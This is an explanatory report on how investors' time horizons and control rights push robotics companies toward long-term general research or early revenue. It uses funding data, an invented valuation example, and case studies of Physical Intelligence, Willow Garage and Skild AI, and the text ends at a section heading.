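# How investors shape the goals of robotics companies: long-term technology and near-term profit

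## Who funds robotics companies and what say the money buys

Robotics companies design, build or operate machines that sense their surroundings and do physical work, such as welding arms, warehouse carts, surgical systems, driverless cars and humanoids. A new robotics company usually spends outside funding for years before a customer pays for a robot. Its funders differ widely in what they expect in return and how soon. Some want a high price for their shares within a few years, while others want a machine for their own factory, a military capability, or simply to see the robot built.

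Those differences matter because a robotics company can nearly always choose what to do first. It can work on a general technology that may take a decade, or it can sell a simpler machine that does one job and brings in cash soon. Founders tend to promise both. Which one the engineers work on in a given year depends partly on who is paying and on the investor horizon, which is the time an investor can wait before it must get its money back or show a result.

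### Why robots take longer to pay than software

A robotics company has to buy motors, sensors and metal for every unit it ships, while a software company can copy a finished program for almost nothing. If a fault turns up after delivery, someone has to go and replace the part. Development is also slow because a new design has to be built before anyone can test it fully. Aescape, a New York company that makes robotic massage tables for hotels and gyms, spent nine years on research and development before going to market, according to *5 lessons for robotics entrepreneurs from Aescape's business model pivot* (Oitzman, 2026).

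Training data is scarce as well. Chatbot developers could start with text already on the internet, but there is no comparable store of data on physical skills such as feeling along a tangled cable. Robotics companies have to collect that data themselves, by running robots or having people steer them remotely. Several companies hope to use it to build a robot foundation model, a large AI model that learns from varied data to control many kinds of robots on many tasks. The technology news site The Information, in *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era*, compares today's robots to a weak predecessor of ChatGPT and says they still can't untangle cables or chop vegetables.

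Robots also have to meet a higher safety standard than chatbots, because a robot that goes wrong can crush a hand. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry coffee and pills to frail residents, and they argue that the scene will stay fiction until someone makes such robots safe. Driverless cars give an idea of how much that might cost. F-Prime, a venture capital firm that invests in robotics, estimates in its yearly survey, *State of Robotics* (2026), that investors put more than $25 billion into driverless-vehicle companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel between 2021 and 2025. It finds only one Western company, Waymo, running driverless cars in meaningful numbers. Safety is only part of the reason, but a taxi service can't open until its cars drive safely almost all the time.

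Installation comes last and has to be repeated at every site. According to a list of robot makers' prices kept by the venture firm Compound, Brightpick charges $1,900 to $2,200 per month for each of its warehouse robots, plus $1,000 per robot at the start and typically $70,000 to prepare the site. For a warehouse with ten robots, preparing the site costs as much as three to four months of the robots' rent.

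Brightpick's monthly fee is an example of "robots as a service", in which the maker keeps the robot and rents it out. Customers like it because they risk little on an unfamiliar machine. The maker pays the full cost of each robot on the first day and recovers it in instalments, so faster growth needs more cash. Aescape used venture capital for this, which is about the most expensive way for a company to finance equipment that loses value every year. It closed an $83 million funding round in early 2025 and restructured about a year later. Frank Britt, its chief executive, told Oitzman that "robotics companies should not be a bank". Aescape now sells its tables outright at roughly half the original effective price, has outside financiers do the lending, and charges a yearly fee for software and service.

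### The funders and how long each can wait

A venture capital fund is the best-known kind of financial investor, meaning an investor that seeks a return from selling its shares. Its managers raise money from pension funds, university endowments and rich families under a partnership agreement that commonly runs for about ten years, perhaps with a year or two of extensions. They spend the first three to five years choosing companies. After that they have to sell the shares and pass the proceeds to the fund's backers.

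Shares in a private company don't trade on an exchange, so fund managers need an exit, an event that lets investors sell their shares, usually a takeover or a stock market listing. Managers want exits early because they generally start raising the next fund well before the current one ends, and past exits are their best way to attract investors. A fund that is in its fourth year when it buys into a robotics company has about six years left, so a robot that needs ten years of development won't be ready in time.

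A fund in this position needs a buyer, not necessarily a profitable company. Venture investors disagree about what buyers will pay for. In *AI Is Getting a Body*, Beer (2026), who is promoting his own firm's portfolio, writes that Alumni Ventures backs companies whose robots already do one specific task for less than human wages, and treats general-purpose ability as a bonus. Other funds pay for the general ability directly. *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends*, Javaheri's (2026) survey for the deal database PitchBook, reports that Physical Intelligence, which builds robot foundation models, raised $600 million in November 2025 in a deal led by Alphabet's growth fund CapitalG. The deal valued the company at $4.8 billion before the new money and $5.4 billion after it. The $4.8 billion was twice the valuation at the end of the previous round, so investors who bought in at that round had doubled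 their money on paper, regardless of what the company was earning.

A strategic investor is a company that invests partly to gain technology, supply or customers for its own business. It often does this through corporate venture capital, which means buying minority stakes in startups, commonly from a dedicated fund. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Javaheri, the investment arm of the Chinese carmaker Geely led a $140.5 million round for Robotera, and the payments company Ant Group led a $100 million round for Zelos, which makes delivery robots. A strategic investor can usually wait longer than a venture fund because it invests from its own balance sheet and has no partners to repay by a set date. But how long it will wait depends on its strategy, which can change under a new chief executive.

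Some robotics teams get all their money from a parent company. A parent can in principle fund a team for longer than any other investor, but its support lasts only until it reviews its spending. F-Prime's list of recent shutdowns includes several that followed such reviews. General Motors ended its robotaxi programme, and Zebra, which sells scanners and warehouse technology, wound down the mobile-robot group it had built on its purchase of the startup Fetch. A parent can also sell the team, and the outcome may then depend on people who have no stake in it. ABB, the Swiss engineering group, planned to sell its robot division to SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, for $5.4 billion. Wessling (2026) reported in *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics* that Chinese regulators blocked the deal in November 2026 out of concern that robot data would go abroad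 to train AI models.

A wealthy patron answers to nobody and can wait as long as the money and the interest last, but the company is at risk if that one person has a change of heart. Full patronage is rare, and rich individuals more often invest alongside funds on similar terms. *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*, a November 2026 article in Institutional Investor, describes the financing of FORT Robotics, which makes safety systems for machines. FORT's backers include the hedge fund Tiger Global, the businessman Mark Cuban and Prologis Ventures, the investment arm of a warehouse landlord, and these three presumably want somewhat different things from the company.

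Governments mostly pay through contracts. They want a capability and seldom ask for shares, and they can fund work that no private investor would, as long as legislators approve the budget each year. Some also buy shares. In-Q-Tel, which invests in startups for US intelligence agencies, backed the legged-robot maker Ghost Robotics, and the state-backed Italian fund CDP Venture Capital led an $81.1 million round for Generative Bionics in December 2025. Governments have a larger effect indirectly, because private investors put money where they expect government orders. Defence and security robots were the largest segment in Javaheri's count for 2025, at $8 billion.

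Public shareholders can sell their shares within seconds, but the company never has to pay them back, so a listed company can lose money for as long as somebody is willing to hold its shares. In F-Prime's figures for the end of 2025, a driverless-trucking company listed since November 2021 has a market value of $7.4 billion and yearly revenue of $2 million. A maker of surgical robots listed since 2000 has a value of $201 billion and revenue of $9.6 billion. The drawback for managers is that a bad quarter becomes public at once and can lower the share price, which makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares.

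### How much money there is, and how little comes back out

Estimates of robotics funding in 2025 range from about $20 billion to about $35 billion. F-Prime counted $20.4 billion, but only for the Americas, Europe and Israel. Javaheri counted $27.7 billion worldwide across 1,009 deals, up from $13.7 billion the year before. *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month* (Keay, 2026) puts the total at about $35 billion, including biotechnology robot companies. Because the trackers cover different regions and define robots differently, comparing one tracker's 2025 total with another's 2026 total can give a misleading growth rate.

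Growth is still very large within a single series. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports later F-Prime figures of $50.7 billion by the end of September 2026 and a projected $60.7 billion for the year, compared with a revised $22.1 billion for 2025. Faisal calls these totals global, but the 2022 to 2024 totals match F-Prime's earlier survey, which left out Asia. Waymo's $16 billion round makes up nearly a third of the nine-month sum. The startup database Crunchbase shows a steadier rise, from $4.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Institutional Investor. Funding has grown faster still in China, and *China robot capital surges past US in global VC boom* (Liao, 2026) reported in August that Chinese robot funding had overtaken American funding.

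Most robotics funding goes to a few companies. F-Prime counted 29 rounds of more than $150 million in 2025, which made up about two thirds of the year's total, while the amounts going into early and mid-sized rounds had barely changed in five years. The boom has therefore helped companies that can ask for half a billion dollars, but a company that needs $10 million to turn a prototype fruit-picking arm into a product faces much the same market as in 2021, and has different investors. *The rationality of irrational robotics investments*, published in the newsletter Robots & Startups, describes smaller funds as the main supporters of robotics.

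Investors have received very little back from robotics companies. Javaheri found 21 exits in 2025 with a combined value of $156.6 million, less than one percent of what investors put in that year. That total certainly understates what they received, since F-Prime, which used the same database with different rules, lists three acquisitions in 2025 of $600 million or more. But F-Prime also calls the lack of exits a headwind for the industry. Exits make it easier for venture funds to raise money, because pension funds that get cash back from one fund can put it into another.

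The exit market has begun to improve. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q3 2025* (2025) described a rebound in stock market listings across venture capital after years of limited options. Beer reports that by October 2026 a humanoid maker had listed in Shanghai and ended its first day up 460%, and that Agility Robotics, another humanoid company, was preparing to list on Nasdaq through a merger with a listed shell company that valued Agility at roughly $2.5 billion.

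### How funders get their way

Investors who buy a large stake usually negotiate control rights (board seats, votes and vetoes) that let them direct or block decisions. The board approves the budget and hires the chief executive. A venture fund that leads a funding round commonly asks for a seat, so founders who control a board of three after their first round may hold two seats out of seven after their fourth. Vetoes typically require the company to get the investors' consent before it sells itself, issues shares that rank ahead of theirs, or takes on large debts. An investor with a veto over debt can't order a founder to build a warehouse robot, but can block a loan to build something else. Some contracts also set a date by which the company must list its shares.

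The next funding round probably influences a startup more than any clause in its investment contract. A startup that raises two years' worth of cash will seek more in about eighteen months, so its managers build what they think the next investor will need to see. They expand the sales team if investors look for signed customers, and make good videos if investors look for videos. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) explains that videos are a poor guide because they may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a room arranged to suit the robot. Outsiders have little else to go on, Newman argues, because robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that anybody can try. Existing investors have particular influence because newcomers notice when a fund that has seen the accounts for three years declines to put in more.

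Customers influence a robotics company's goals through purchase orders, whether or not they own shares. Digit, Agility's humanoid, has a body meant for many kinds of work, but Beer notes that its paid hours come almost entirely from moving totes, the plastic bins used in warehouses. That was the work warehouses were paying for. Orders can also help a company in its dealings with investors. In July 2026, the London startup Humanoid raised $152 million at a billion-dollar valuation, with the German engineering group Bosch as contract manufacturer and a claimed 34,000 pre-orders, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*. A pre-order commits the buyer to much less than buying a working robot does, but it shows investors that someone with a factory is interested.

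The most forceful way for investors to change a company's direction is to replace its chief executive. At Aescape, Britt took over from the co-founder Eric Litman when the company restructured through a general assignment, a procedure that Oitzman describes as cheaper than bankruptcy and friendlier to investors. The company also changed its sales leadership and how it charged customers. Britt, who came from venture capital and had spent more than four years at Starbucks, describes Aescape as an engineering startup that had to become an "execution machine". Oitzman tells the story through Britt and does not report who pushed for the change, so this cannot be called a case of investors removing a founder. It still follows a familiar sequence in which a company does research, raises a large round, has disappointing finances, and brings in a manager with an operating background.

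### An invented example: two projects, one budget

An invented example illustrates the effect of an investor's time horizon. A robotics company can afford one of two projects, each costing $60 million today. Project A is a single-purpose machine that is certain to return $200 million in year 4. Project B is a general-purpose robot with a 30% chance of returning $1.5 billion in year 10 and a 70% chance of returning nothing, so it returns $450 million on average.

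Money that arrives later is worth less today, because the investor could have invested it elsewhere in the meantime. The discount rate is the yearly return that the investor gives up by waiting. At a discount rate r, a payment of P in year n is worth P / (1 + r)^n today.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | $200M in year 4 | $450M in year 10 |
| Worth today at 10% | $136.6M | $173.5M |
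| Worth today at 20% | $96.5M | $72.7M |

These values are before the $60 million cost, which is the same for both. At 10% the general-purpose robot wins comfortably, and at 20% it loses by nearly as much. The two are equal where (1 + r)^6 = 450/200, which gives a rate of about 14.5%. Both investors have read the same engineering reports and agree about the odds. They differ only in what a year costs them, and a patron or a state fund that is content with 10% will tell the company to build a different robot from the one that a fund with a 20% target would choose. (Paying for B in stages, with the right to stop after bad results, would improve its figures.)

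Suppose the investor is a venture fund with a 10% discount rate that must sell in year 6. Project A is unaffected, since it has paid out by then. The fund's return on Project B depends on what a buyer will pay. If the odds still look like 30% in year 6, a buyer who also uses a 10% rate will pay $307.4 million for the project with four years left to wait. That is worth $173.5 million today, the same as holding the project to the end, so the deadline costs the fund nothing.

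A buyer who wants a 20% annual return will pay only $217 million, worth $122.5 million today, so the fund should have chosen A. A becomes the better choice once the price falls below $242 million, which is what a buyer who wants about 16.8% would pay. A 21% cut in the price, or a 21% chance of finding no buyer at all, is enough to make a patient investor with a deadline back the single-purpose machine. Both seem plausible when exits are as scarce as they were in 2024 and 2025.

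The prospect of a sale can also make an impatient fund prefer the longer project. If a fund wants 20% a year and can count on selling B in year 6 to a buyer content with 10%, it values B at $102.9 million today, more than the $96.5 million from waiting for A to pay out. This may be part of why impatient investors have put money into robots that are many years from earning: they expect to sell to more patient investors later.

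The deadline also changes what the fund will ask for from its board seat. Suppose the company can move some engineers in year 5 to a polished trial at a customer's site. This lowers B's chance of success from 30% to 27% and its average return by $45 million, but the trial reassures buyers enough that they accept a return of 15% a year instead of 20%. The price in year 6 rises from $217 million to about $231.6 million, even though the buyer knows about the lower odds, so a fund that has to sell that year will vote for the trial.

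## The case for research before revenue

In the invented example, the single-purpose machine and the general-purpose robot were separate projects, and choosing one meant only giving up the other. But some founders believe a company that starts by selling the single-purpose machine will probably never build the general-purpose robot, so it should do the research first and seek revenue later. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that builds robot foundation models, is the best-known company to act on this belief. It has raised more than a billion dollars and reportedly had no revenue in October 2026.

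### One model for many robots

Karol Hausman, the company's chief executive, gave his reasons in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast interview with two people from a venture firm that had invested in his company. He points out that more than ten years ago, robots could already clean an entire house if a person steered them remotely. Their arms and wheels were good enough, but they lacked the intelligence to do the work on their own. Hausman argues that a company designing one robot for one job makes less progress on that intelligence than it could.

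CapitalG's *Physical Intelligence* (2025), in which Alphabet's growth fund explains its investment, makes the economic argument that a company can pay once for a base model and then adapt it to many uses with little extra data. Suppose, for illustration, that a single-purpose system costs $50 million to develop, a general model costs $1 billion, and adapting the general model to each new job costs $5 million. The general model then saves $45 million per job and has paid for itself by the 23rd job. If each adaptation costs $30 million instead, it takes 50 jobs. The argument therefore depends heavily on how cheaply the model adapts to work it wasn't trained for.

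Proponents of research before revenue see customers as a distraction. For example, a warehouse might pay for a robot to pick shampoo bottles out of bins, and the robot might drop one in twenty. The quickest fix may be a special gripper, or a rule that works only for those bins. Either could satisfy the customer without teaching the company anything that would help a robot fold a shirt. After a year of such fixes, the engineers would be busy maintaining them and the sales staff would be looking for more warehouses. Hausman says robotics startups often begin with a grand vision, pick an application, cut corners to make it work, and end up as warehouse-picking companies. As a small example of how little can carry over between tasks, his colleague Tobi Springenberg says a few dozen human corrections taught a robot to press coffee grounds more gently but did not make it better at folding boxes.

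The history Hausman describes has another possible explanation. A company whose general technology didn't work would also retreat to a narrow product, because it would have nothing else to sell. From outside, it would look the same as a company whose customers had drawn it away from general research. Showing that customers were the cause would require cases where the general research was going well when the first big order arrived, and Hausman doesn't name any.

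He expects working robots to become the largest source of training data, because a robot that does profitable work collects data at a negative cost. This is the data flywheel, the claimed loop in which working robots produce data that improves the model, which then wins more work. But he objects to choosing one application. According to the podcast The Generalist's introduction to a March 2026 interview with him, the company's whole bet depends on resisting every commercial pressure to specialise. Physical Intelligence therefore needs its models to be used in many workplaces that it doesn't have to run itself.

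### Physical Intelligence and its backers

Seven people founded the company in 2024. Hausman came from Google DeepMind, Sergey Levine from the University of California, Berkeley, and Chelsea Finn from Stanford. Brian Ichter and Quan Vuong were also robot-learning researchers. Adnan Esmail had built hardware at Tesla and the defence company Anduril, and Lachy Groom was an investor and former executive at the payments company Stripe.

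*Physical Intelligence*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports that the robotics company had raised $1.07 billion by the end of 2025. It raised $70 million in March 2024, $400 million that November at a valuation of $2.4 billion, and $600 million a year later at $5.6 billion (slightly above PitchBook's figure). The backers include Jeff Bezos, OpenAI, and the venture firms Sequoia, Thrive, Lux and Khosla. According to The Robot Report, the fund manager T. Rowe Price also invested.

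In February 2026, Physical Intelligence described its work with two partners. Weave has robots folding laundry in San Francisco laundromats, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Each partner builds the robots, finds the customers and employs the people who step in remotely when a robot gets stuck, while Physical Intelligence supplies the model. The company compares this to writing an app that needs to understand language, where the developer pays to use an existing language model instead of training one (Physical Intelligence, 2026).

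The company opened this arrangement to others on 13 October 2026 with a test version of an API, an interface that lets outside developers' programs use its models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains the procedure. A developer records people steering the robot through a task, uploads the recordings, and starts a training run on computers that Physical Intelligence manages. The adapted model then controls the robot over the internet. The developer watches where it fails, records more examples of those cases, and repeats the process. After four days, one early user, Almond, had a robot filing the rough edges off its own parts.

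Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Physical Intelligence was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). The company had raised money at a valuation of $11.5 billion earlier in the year. Bloomberg's sources said it had no revenue yet and that the API had increased investors' interest. The talks had not produced a deal by 27 October.

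### Leaving the applications to others

Physical Intelligence writes that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each need "an entire company", and it would like other people to start those companies using its API. They can learn how a warehouse runs, pass the safety inspections and send someone out when a motor fails, while Physical Intelligence's researchers work on a model that serves all of them. Developers also tend to ask for things that help other developers, such as faster training or support for another kind of arm, so their requests distract from research less than one big customer's complaints would.

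But the pull toward commercial work remains. In June 2026, Physical Intelligence was working with the delivery-robot company Robot.com on a custom model for its new wheeled humanoid, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. By October, Robot.com was among the early users of Physical Intelligence's API. Perhaps the company is using the API to let partners do this kind of custom work themselves.

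*机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* ("Has the OpenAI of robotics arrived?"), an October 2026 article in 钛媒体, reports that several people in the Chinese robotics industry doubt Physical Intelligence's API will sell well. A founder in Singapore expects robot makers to pay for a trial but to find the fees too high for permanent use, especially where labour is cheap. Physical Intelligence has not published prices, and it admits that some early users had trouble with their network connections. Factories may want the model installed on their own premises, and they may want a supplier who will pay when a robot breaks something. Meeting either demand would probably mean sending engineers to customers' sites, which the company set out to avoid.

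Data is a more serious problem. An engineer in the same article says that recordings of real robots, especially of their failures, are often a robotics company's main asset, and that uploading them could help train a model that also serves its competitors. If so, the companies with the most useful data have the most reason not to upload it. Physical Intelligence would then get its diverse data from small developers and hackathon entrants, whose robots work far fewer hours. Weave and Ultra did let it train on their data, so the objection doesn't apply to every company.

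### Why investors accept the wait

The simplest reason is the size of the potential market. CapitalG writes that the world spends tens of trillions of dollars a year on physical work done by people. If an investor buys at the reported $20 billion valuation and wants 20% a year for ten years, the company must then be worth $20 billion × 1.2^10, or about $124 billion, on average across good and bad outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of success and failure is worth nothing, success has to be worth about $413 billion. New shares issued along the way would raise that figure. At a valuation of ten times yearly revenue, the company would need roughly $41 billion in revenue, which is about 0.4% of $10 trillion, the lowest amount that "tens of trillions" could mean.

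This looks achievable for a company that operates its own robots and keeps the revenue from their work. However, a company that sells only the model gets a fraction of what its customers earn. If robot operators pay it a tenth of their revenue, they would have to earn about ten times as much to justify the same valuation, or $413 billion a year, which is about 4% of the $10 trillion.

Investors are also backing a team. CapitalG calls Physical Intelligence's team the strongest in robotics AI and names five of its researchers as architects of the field's main advances. Few people have that kind of record, and several companies want them. In June, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (Dotson, 2026) reported on one rival's funding. Another rival, Skild AI, was valued at $14 billion in January and, unlike Physical Intelligence, already earns substantial revenue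 from customers. OpenAI, one of Physical Intelligence's backers, is also hiring for robotics.

Pursuing revenue could even do harm, at least in the short run. Levine has explained on the podcast Automated why the company runs more like a laboratory than a startup. It publishes its methods and released the weights of its first model, π0, for anyone to use. Researchers who join for this work might leave if their manager moved them to work on shampoo bottles, and an investor who has paid mainly for the researchers has reason to keep them interested.

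The history of chatbots gives investors some reason to wait. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many tasks without special training in 2020, two years before ChatGPT made such models famous. Lee dates the equivalent moment for robots to July 2023, when Google announced its RT-2 model. The Information, by contrast, places today's robots in the GPT-2 era, before GPT-3. The comparison may therefore be right about the direction of progress, but it is a poor guide to the timing. It is also a mixed precedent for research before revenue, because OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, when the model was still hard to use.

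### Patience and the next buyer

The investor who holds for ten years is betting on robots. Someone else could buy the same shares at the same price, also wanting 20% a year, but plan to sell after two years. That buyer only needs the company to be worth $20 billion × 1.2^2, or $28.8 billion, in 2028. The company's robots don't have to earn anything by then, as long as another investor is willing to pay that price. Both investors will tell the founder to take all the time he needs, but only the first is being patient with research. The second is confident that other investors will pay more.

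Physical Intelligence's valuation has only risen so far, so its history doesn't show whether its investors are patient. If the $20 billion valuation includes $1 billion of new money, existing shares would be worth $19 billion, about 65% more than at the $11.5 billion valuation earlier in 2026. Even investors who want near-term profit would be patient with that gain. A better test would be a year in which the research disappoints and the next round comes at a lower price or doesn't come at all. Patient investors would then put in more money, while others would push for near-term revenue from uses such as warehouse work.

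A rising price doesn't prove there is a bubble either. Suppose that in 2024 investors gave the general model a 5% chance of working, and that two years of results raised this to 20%. A fair price would have quadrupled, even with no revenue. Hausman told Sequoia that he had expected to wait about five years for a robot to do something valuable in a commercial setting, and that the company had done it much sooner. But O'Shei (2026), in *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics*, sees high valuations as a sign of investors chasing a sector. He objects that a general model doesn't stop sensors drifting or parts wearing out, and that each stoppage on a factory line reduces the labour the robot was supposed to save.

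The founders' timetable suggests that the venture funds, at least, are counting on a sale. TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), an unofficial summary of an interview with Hausman and Groom, reports that they consider a 15-year effort realistic. Most venture funds don't last that long, so if the founders are right, funds that invested in 2024 will have to sell their shares before the work is finished, even if they care a great deal about the research.

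Avenir and Lux Capital, which may lead the new round, already own shares. They know more than an outsider, so their willingness to buy again is encouraging. But a higher price would also raise the reported value of their existing shares, so an offer from them would be weaker evidence than the same offer from a new investor.

Sequoia's interviewers seem to feel some of this tension. When they asked how the company would sell its technology, Hausman answered, "we don't know yet". One of them, Alfred Lin, pointed out that driverless cars had taken from 2007 to 2025 to become barely useful between San Francisco and its suburbs, and asked how long general robots would take. Hausman replied that mistakes matter less in many tasks than in driving and that models have improved, but he didn't say how many years it would take. A larger or less optimistic shareholder could have insisted on an estimate.

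### Willow Garage, where nobody needed to sell

Willow Garage came close to testing research before revenue without investors who needed to sell to a later buyer. Scott Hassan, a programmer who had helped write the first version of Google's search engine and later sold his own company to Yahoo, founded the robotics laboratory in Menlo Park, California, in 2006 and paid for it himself. It had no investment fund with a fixed end date and no industrial customers to please, so its staff could spend years on robots that might one day help people at home.

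Willow Garage's best-known machine was the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. In 2010 the company gave eleven of them to universities and other research groups, which had to share what they developed, and then put the robot on sale for $400,000. It also led the development of the Robot Operating System, known as ROS. Despite its name, ROS is a set of free tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system and lets a robot's separate programs exchange messages. A program that finds a cup in a camera image can pass the cup's position to a program that moves the arm, even if different people wrote the two programs. Before ROS, many research groups rewrote this messaging software for each new robot.

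In February 2013, Willow Garage announced that it would seek commercial work and try to support itself. By August, most of the staff had moved to Suitable Technologies, another of Hassan's companies, which sold screens on wheels for attending meetings remotely. Clearpath, a Canadian robot maker, took over support for the PR2, and the laboratory had closed by early 2014.

Hassan was far more patient than a venture fund, but once he wanted the laboratory to pay its own way, it had about six months to become a different kind of company. It had never built up an income or found a second backer. Its paying customers were mostly researchers, who wanted a general machine as much as its own engineers did. Selling to them did not distract from the research, but too few of them had $400,000 to spend. Physical Intelligence's developers resemble those customers, which helps keep its research general,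 but it is unclear whether enough of them will pay.

Willow Garage also shows that freedom from customers isn't enough. It had about six years without commercial pressure, but its PR2 never became a household robot. Supporters of research before revenue can reasonably say that the laboratory was too early. Engineers in those years mostly wrote separate programs for seeing, planning and moving, an approach that Hausman thinks could never have coped with the variety of the real world. That defence is uncomfortable for investors, because nobody in 2010 could be sure the approach was wrong, and today's approach might also be wrong without anyone being sure of it yet.

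A better defence of Willow Garage is that its software, ROS, remained in use after the laboratory closed. Willow Garage had helped set up a separate non-profit for ROS in 2012, and the software became a standard tool in robotics research and at many companies. Former employees also started robot companies, including Fetch, which Zebra later bought. A company with warehouse customers in 2008 would have had little reason to give such software away to its competitors, so perhaps only research without revenue could have produced it.

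But Hassan didn't get a return from ROS, because anyone could use it for free. A patron can accept that, but a venture fund's backers would count a free tool that helps the whole industry as a loss. Physical Intelligence has given away its early models, but it plans to charge for its latest ones. If its investors lose patience, how much of its work survives will depend on how much it has released by then.

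## The case for selling robots early

When Scott Hassan asked Willow Garage to support itself, the laboratory had almost no income. People who favour selling early think robotics companies should avoid that position by finding paying customers while the technology is still rough, both for the money and for what customers teach them. Their main example is Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company that, like Physical Intelligence, builds a robot foundation model. In September 2026 Skild announced $100 million in run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A month later, Physical Intelligence reportedly had no revenue.

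### What customers teach

Skild AI's founders make the argument for selling robots early most fully in their post *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*. They write that their model took a week to cook its first egg and another two months to cook eggs reliably in different kitchens. A research team can move on to another task after the first egg, but a café that pays for the robot will insist that it cook eggs reliably.

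Customers also care about speed, which researchers can easily neglect. Skild gives the example of a factory line with ten stations, half of them run by people, where every station has to finish in about the same time. If each person takes 30 seconds and one robot takes 300, the line makes 12 products an hour instead of 120, even when the robot makes no mistakes.

Selling robots early can also help keep engineers working on reliability. Engineers work on whatever their managers celebrate, and Skild's founders think a company that celebrates impressive videos will struggle to keep good people on the dull work of removing failures. They say they chose to reward deployment instead, though they still make impressive videos, and they launched their latest model, S1, with a robot that pots plants and makes pancakes.

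Skild AI credits its customers with the idea behind S1, a model that can copy a task from one video without retraining. Factories kept changing parts and layouts, and Skild would have had to keep collecting new training data after each change. The company doubts it would have made this a priority "in research land". The dates only partly support that account. By its own count, Skild's first commercial deployment came around November 2025, but in January 2026 it was already calling this kind of on-the-spot learning its key breakthrough and citing a year of results. Customers therefore can't have supplied the method, though they may have persuaded Skild to use it for learning new tasks. Earlier, it had mostly helped robots cope with unfamiliar bodies or a jammed wheel.

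Selling robots early can also give a company more data. In The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026), Abhinav Gupta, Skild's president, says whoever leads in deployment will also lead in data. A laboratory can't easily reproduce a worn conveyor or a night shift that stacks boxes differently. But a robot has to be fairly capable before anyone will let it into a building to collect such data, so Skild starts in factories and warehouses, where conditions vary least, and plans to reach homes last. According to Nvidia, which supplies Skild's computing and owns some of its shares, Skild trains its general model on data from customers' sites only where their contracts allow it. A later section considers whether such data makes a model more capable in general.

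### Skild's backers

Gupta and Deepak Pathak, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Skild in 2023. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Skild* describes a first meeting on a Thursday and a deal by the following Tuesday. Sequoia announced its investment and its partner's board seat along with a $300 million round that valued Skild at $1.5 billion. Customers came later, and Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, could find none reported as of November 2024.

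In January 2026, SoftBank led a round of about $1.4 billion that valued Skild at more than $14 billion. Nvidia's venture arm and Jeff Bezos joined, along with strategic investors including Samsung, LG, Schneider Electric and the hospital operator CommonSpirit. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026) reported that the valuation had more than tripled in seven months. Skild put its 2025 revenue at about $30 million, so the round valued the company at more than 460 times that amount.

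They probably weren't paying for that revenue, since investors were valuing Physical Intelligence in the billions when it had none. Sequoia and Bezos have backed both companies, and an investor who owns shares in each doesn't have to decide which founders are right about customers.

Early revenue is also supposed to make a company less dependent on investors, because a company whose customers cover its costs can refuse a bad funding offer. Skild has raised over $2 billion, which is twenty years of revenue at its September pace. It doesn't publish its costs, so outsiders can't tell how close its revenue is to covering them.

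### Where the $100 million comes from

Skild's run rate of $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. The Next Web reported that Skild earned its $30 million of 2025 revenue in less than six months, an average of at least $5 million a month. Its monthly revenue has therefore grown by two thirds at most, even though the run rate is more than three times the 2025 total. If Skild earned all of the $30 million after its first commercial deployment, it was making about $15 million a month at the end of 2025, well above its present pace. Some of that money was probably payment for development work or one-off sales.

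Skild discloses the shares of only two lines of business.

| Line of business | Share of revenue | Scaled to a year |
|---|---|---|
| "Mobility" (Skild gives no definition) | 10% | $10M |
| Fetch warehouse robots | 4% | $4M |
| Everything else, with no breakdown | 86% | $86M |

Skild bought Fetch, a mobile-robot business, from Zebra in April 2026. Zebra received cash and a stake in Skild, according to Evertiq's *Skild AI acquires Zebra’s robotics automation business* (2026). Fetch is the only acquired business in the revenue breakdown, so acquisitions seem to account for about 4% of revenue. The general model can account for at most the other 96%, but Skild doesn't say how much of that came from the model and how much from robots, installation or engineers' time.

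The Next Web's *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* reports that Skild AI's software runs on hundreds of robots. If there are fewer than a thousand, $100 million in run-rate revenue means customers pay more than $100,000 a year per robot on average. Agility Robotics asks about that much for an entire humanoid with maintenance included. That would be a very high price for software alone, so I suspect a good part of it pays for engineering work.

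S1 can't have contributed much to the revenue, which came from earlier versions. Skild released S1 about two weeks before announcing the $100 million, and *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026) reports that it should be ready to install in 2027.

Skild counts more than 60 paying customers, up from eight earlier in 2026. Over the same months it acquired the assets of Fetch, which already had customers. Oitzman (2026) reports in *Skild acquires Fetch Robotics assets from Zebra* that Skild plans to keep supporting those customers. Skild hasn't said whether it includes them in the 60. If it does, the acquisition could explain much of the growth in customers while adding little revenue.

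Skild names only a few of its other customers and gives no revenue for any of them. With Nvidia and the contract manufacturer Foxconn, it is putting robots to work assembling Nvidia's computer systems. It is still working towards deployment at Sumitomo Wiring Systems, and its kitchen robots for the trading house Mitsui are at the pilot stage. The average customer pays about $1.7 million a year, but one or two large contracts could make up most of the revenue. The best-documented site belongs to Nvidia, a shareholder that gains when Skild looks successful, so it is weaker evidence of demand than an unrelated customer's factory would be.

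### Renting Digit by the month

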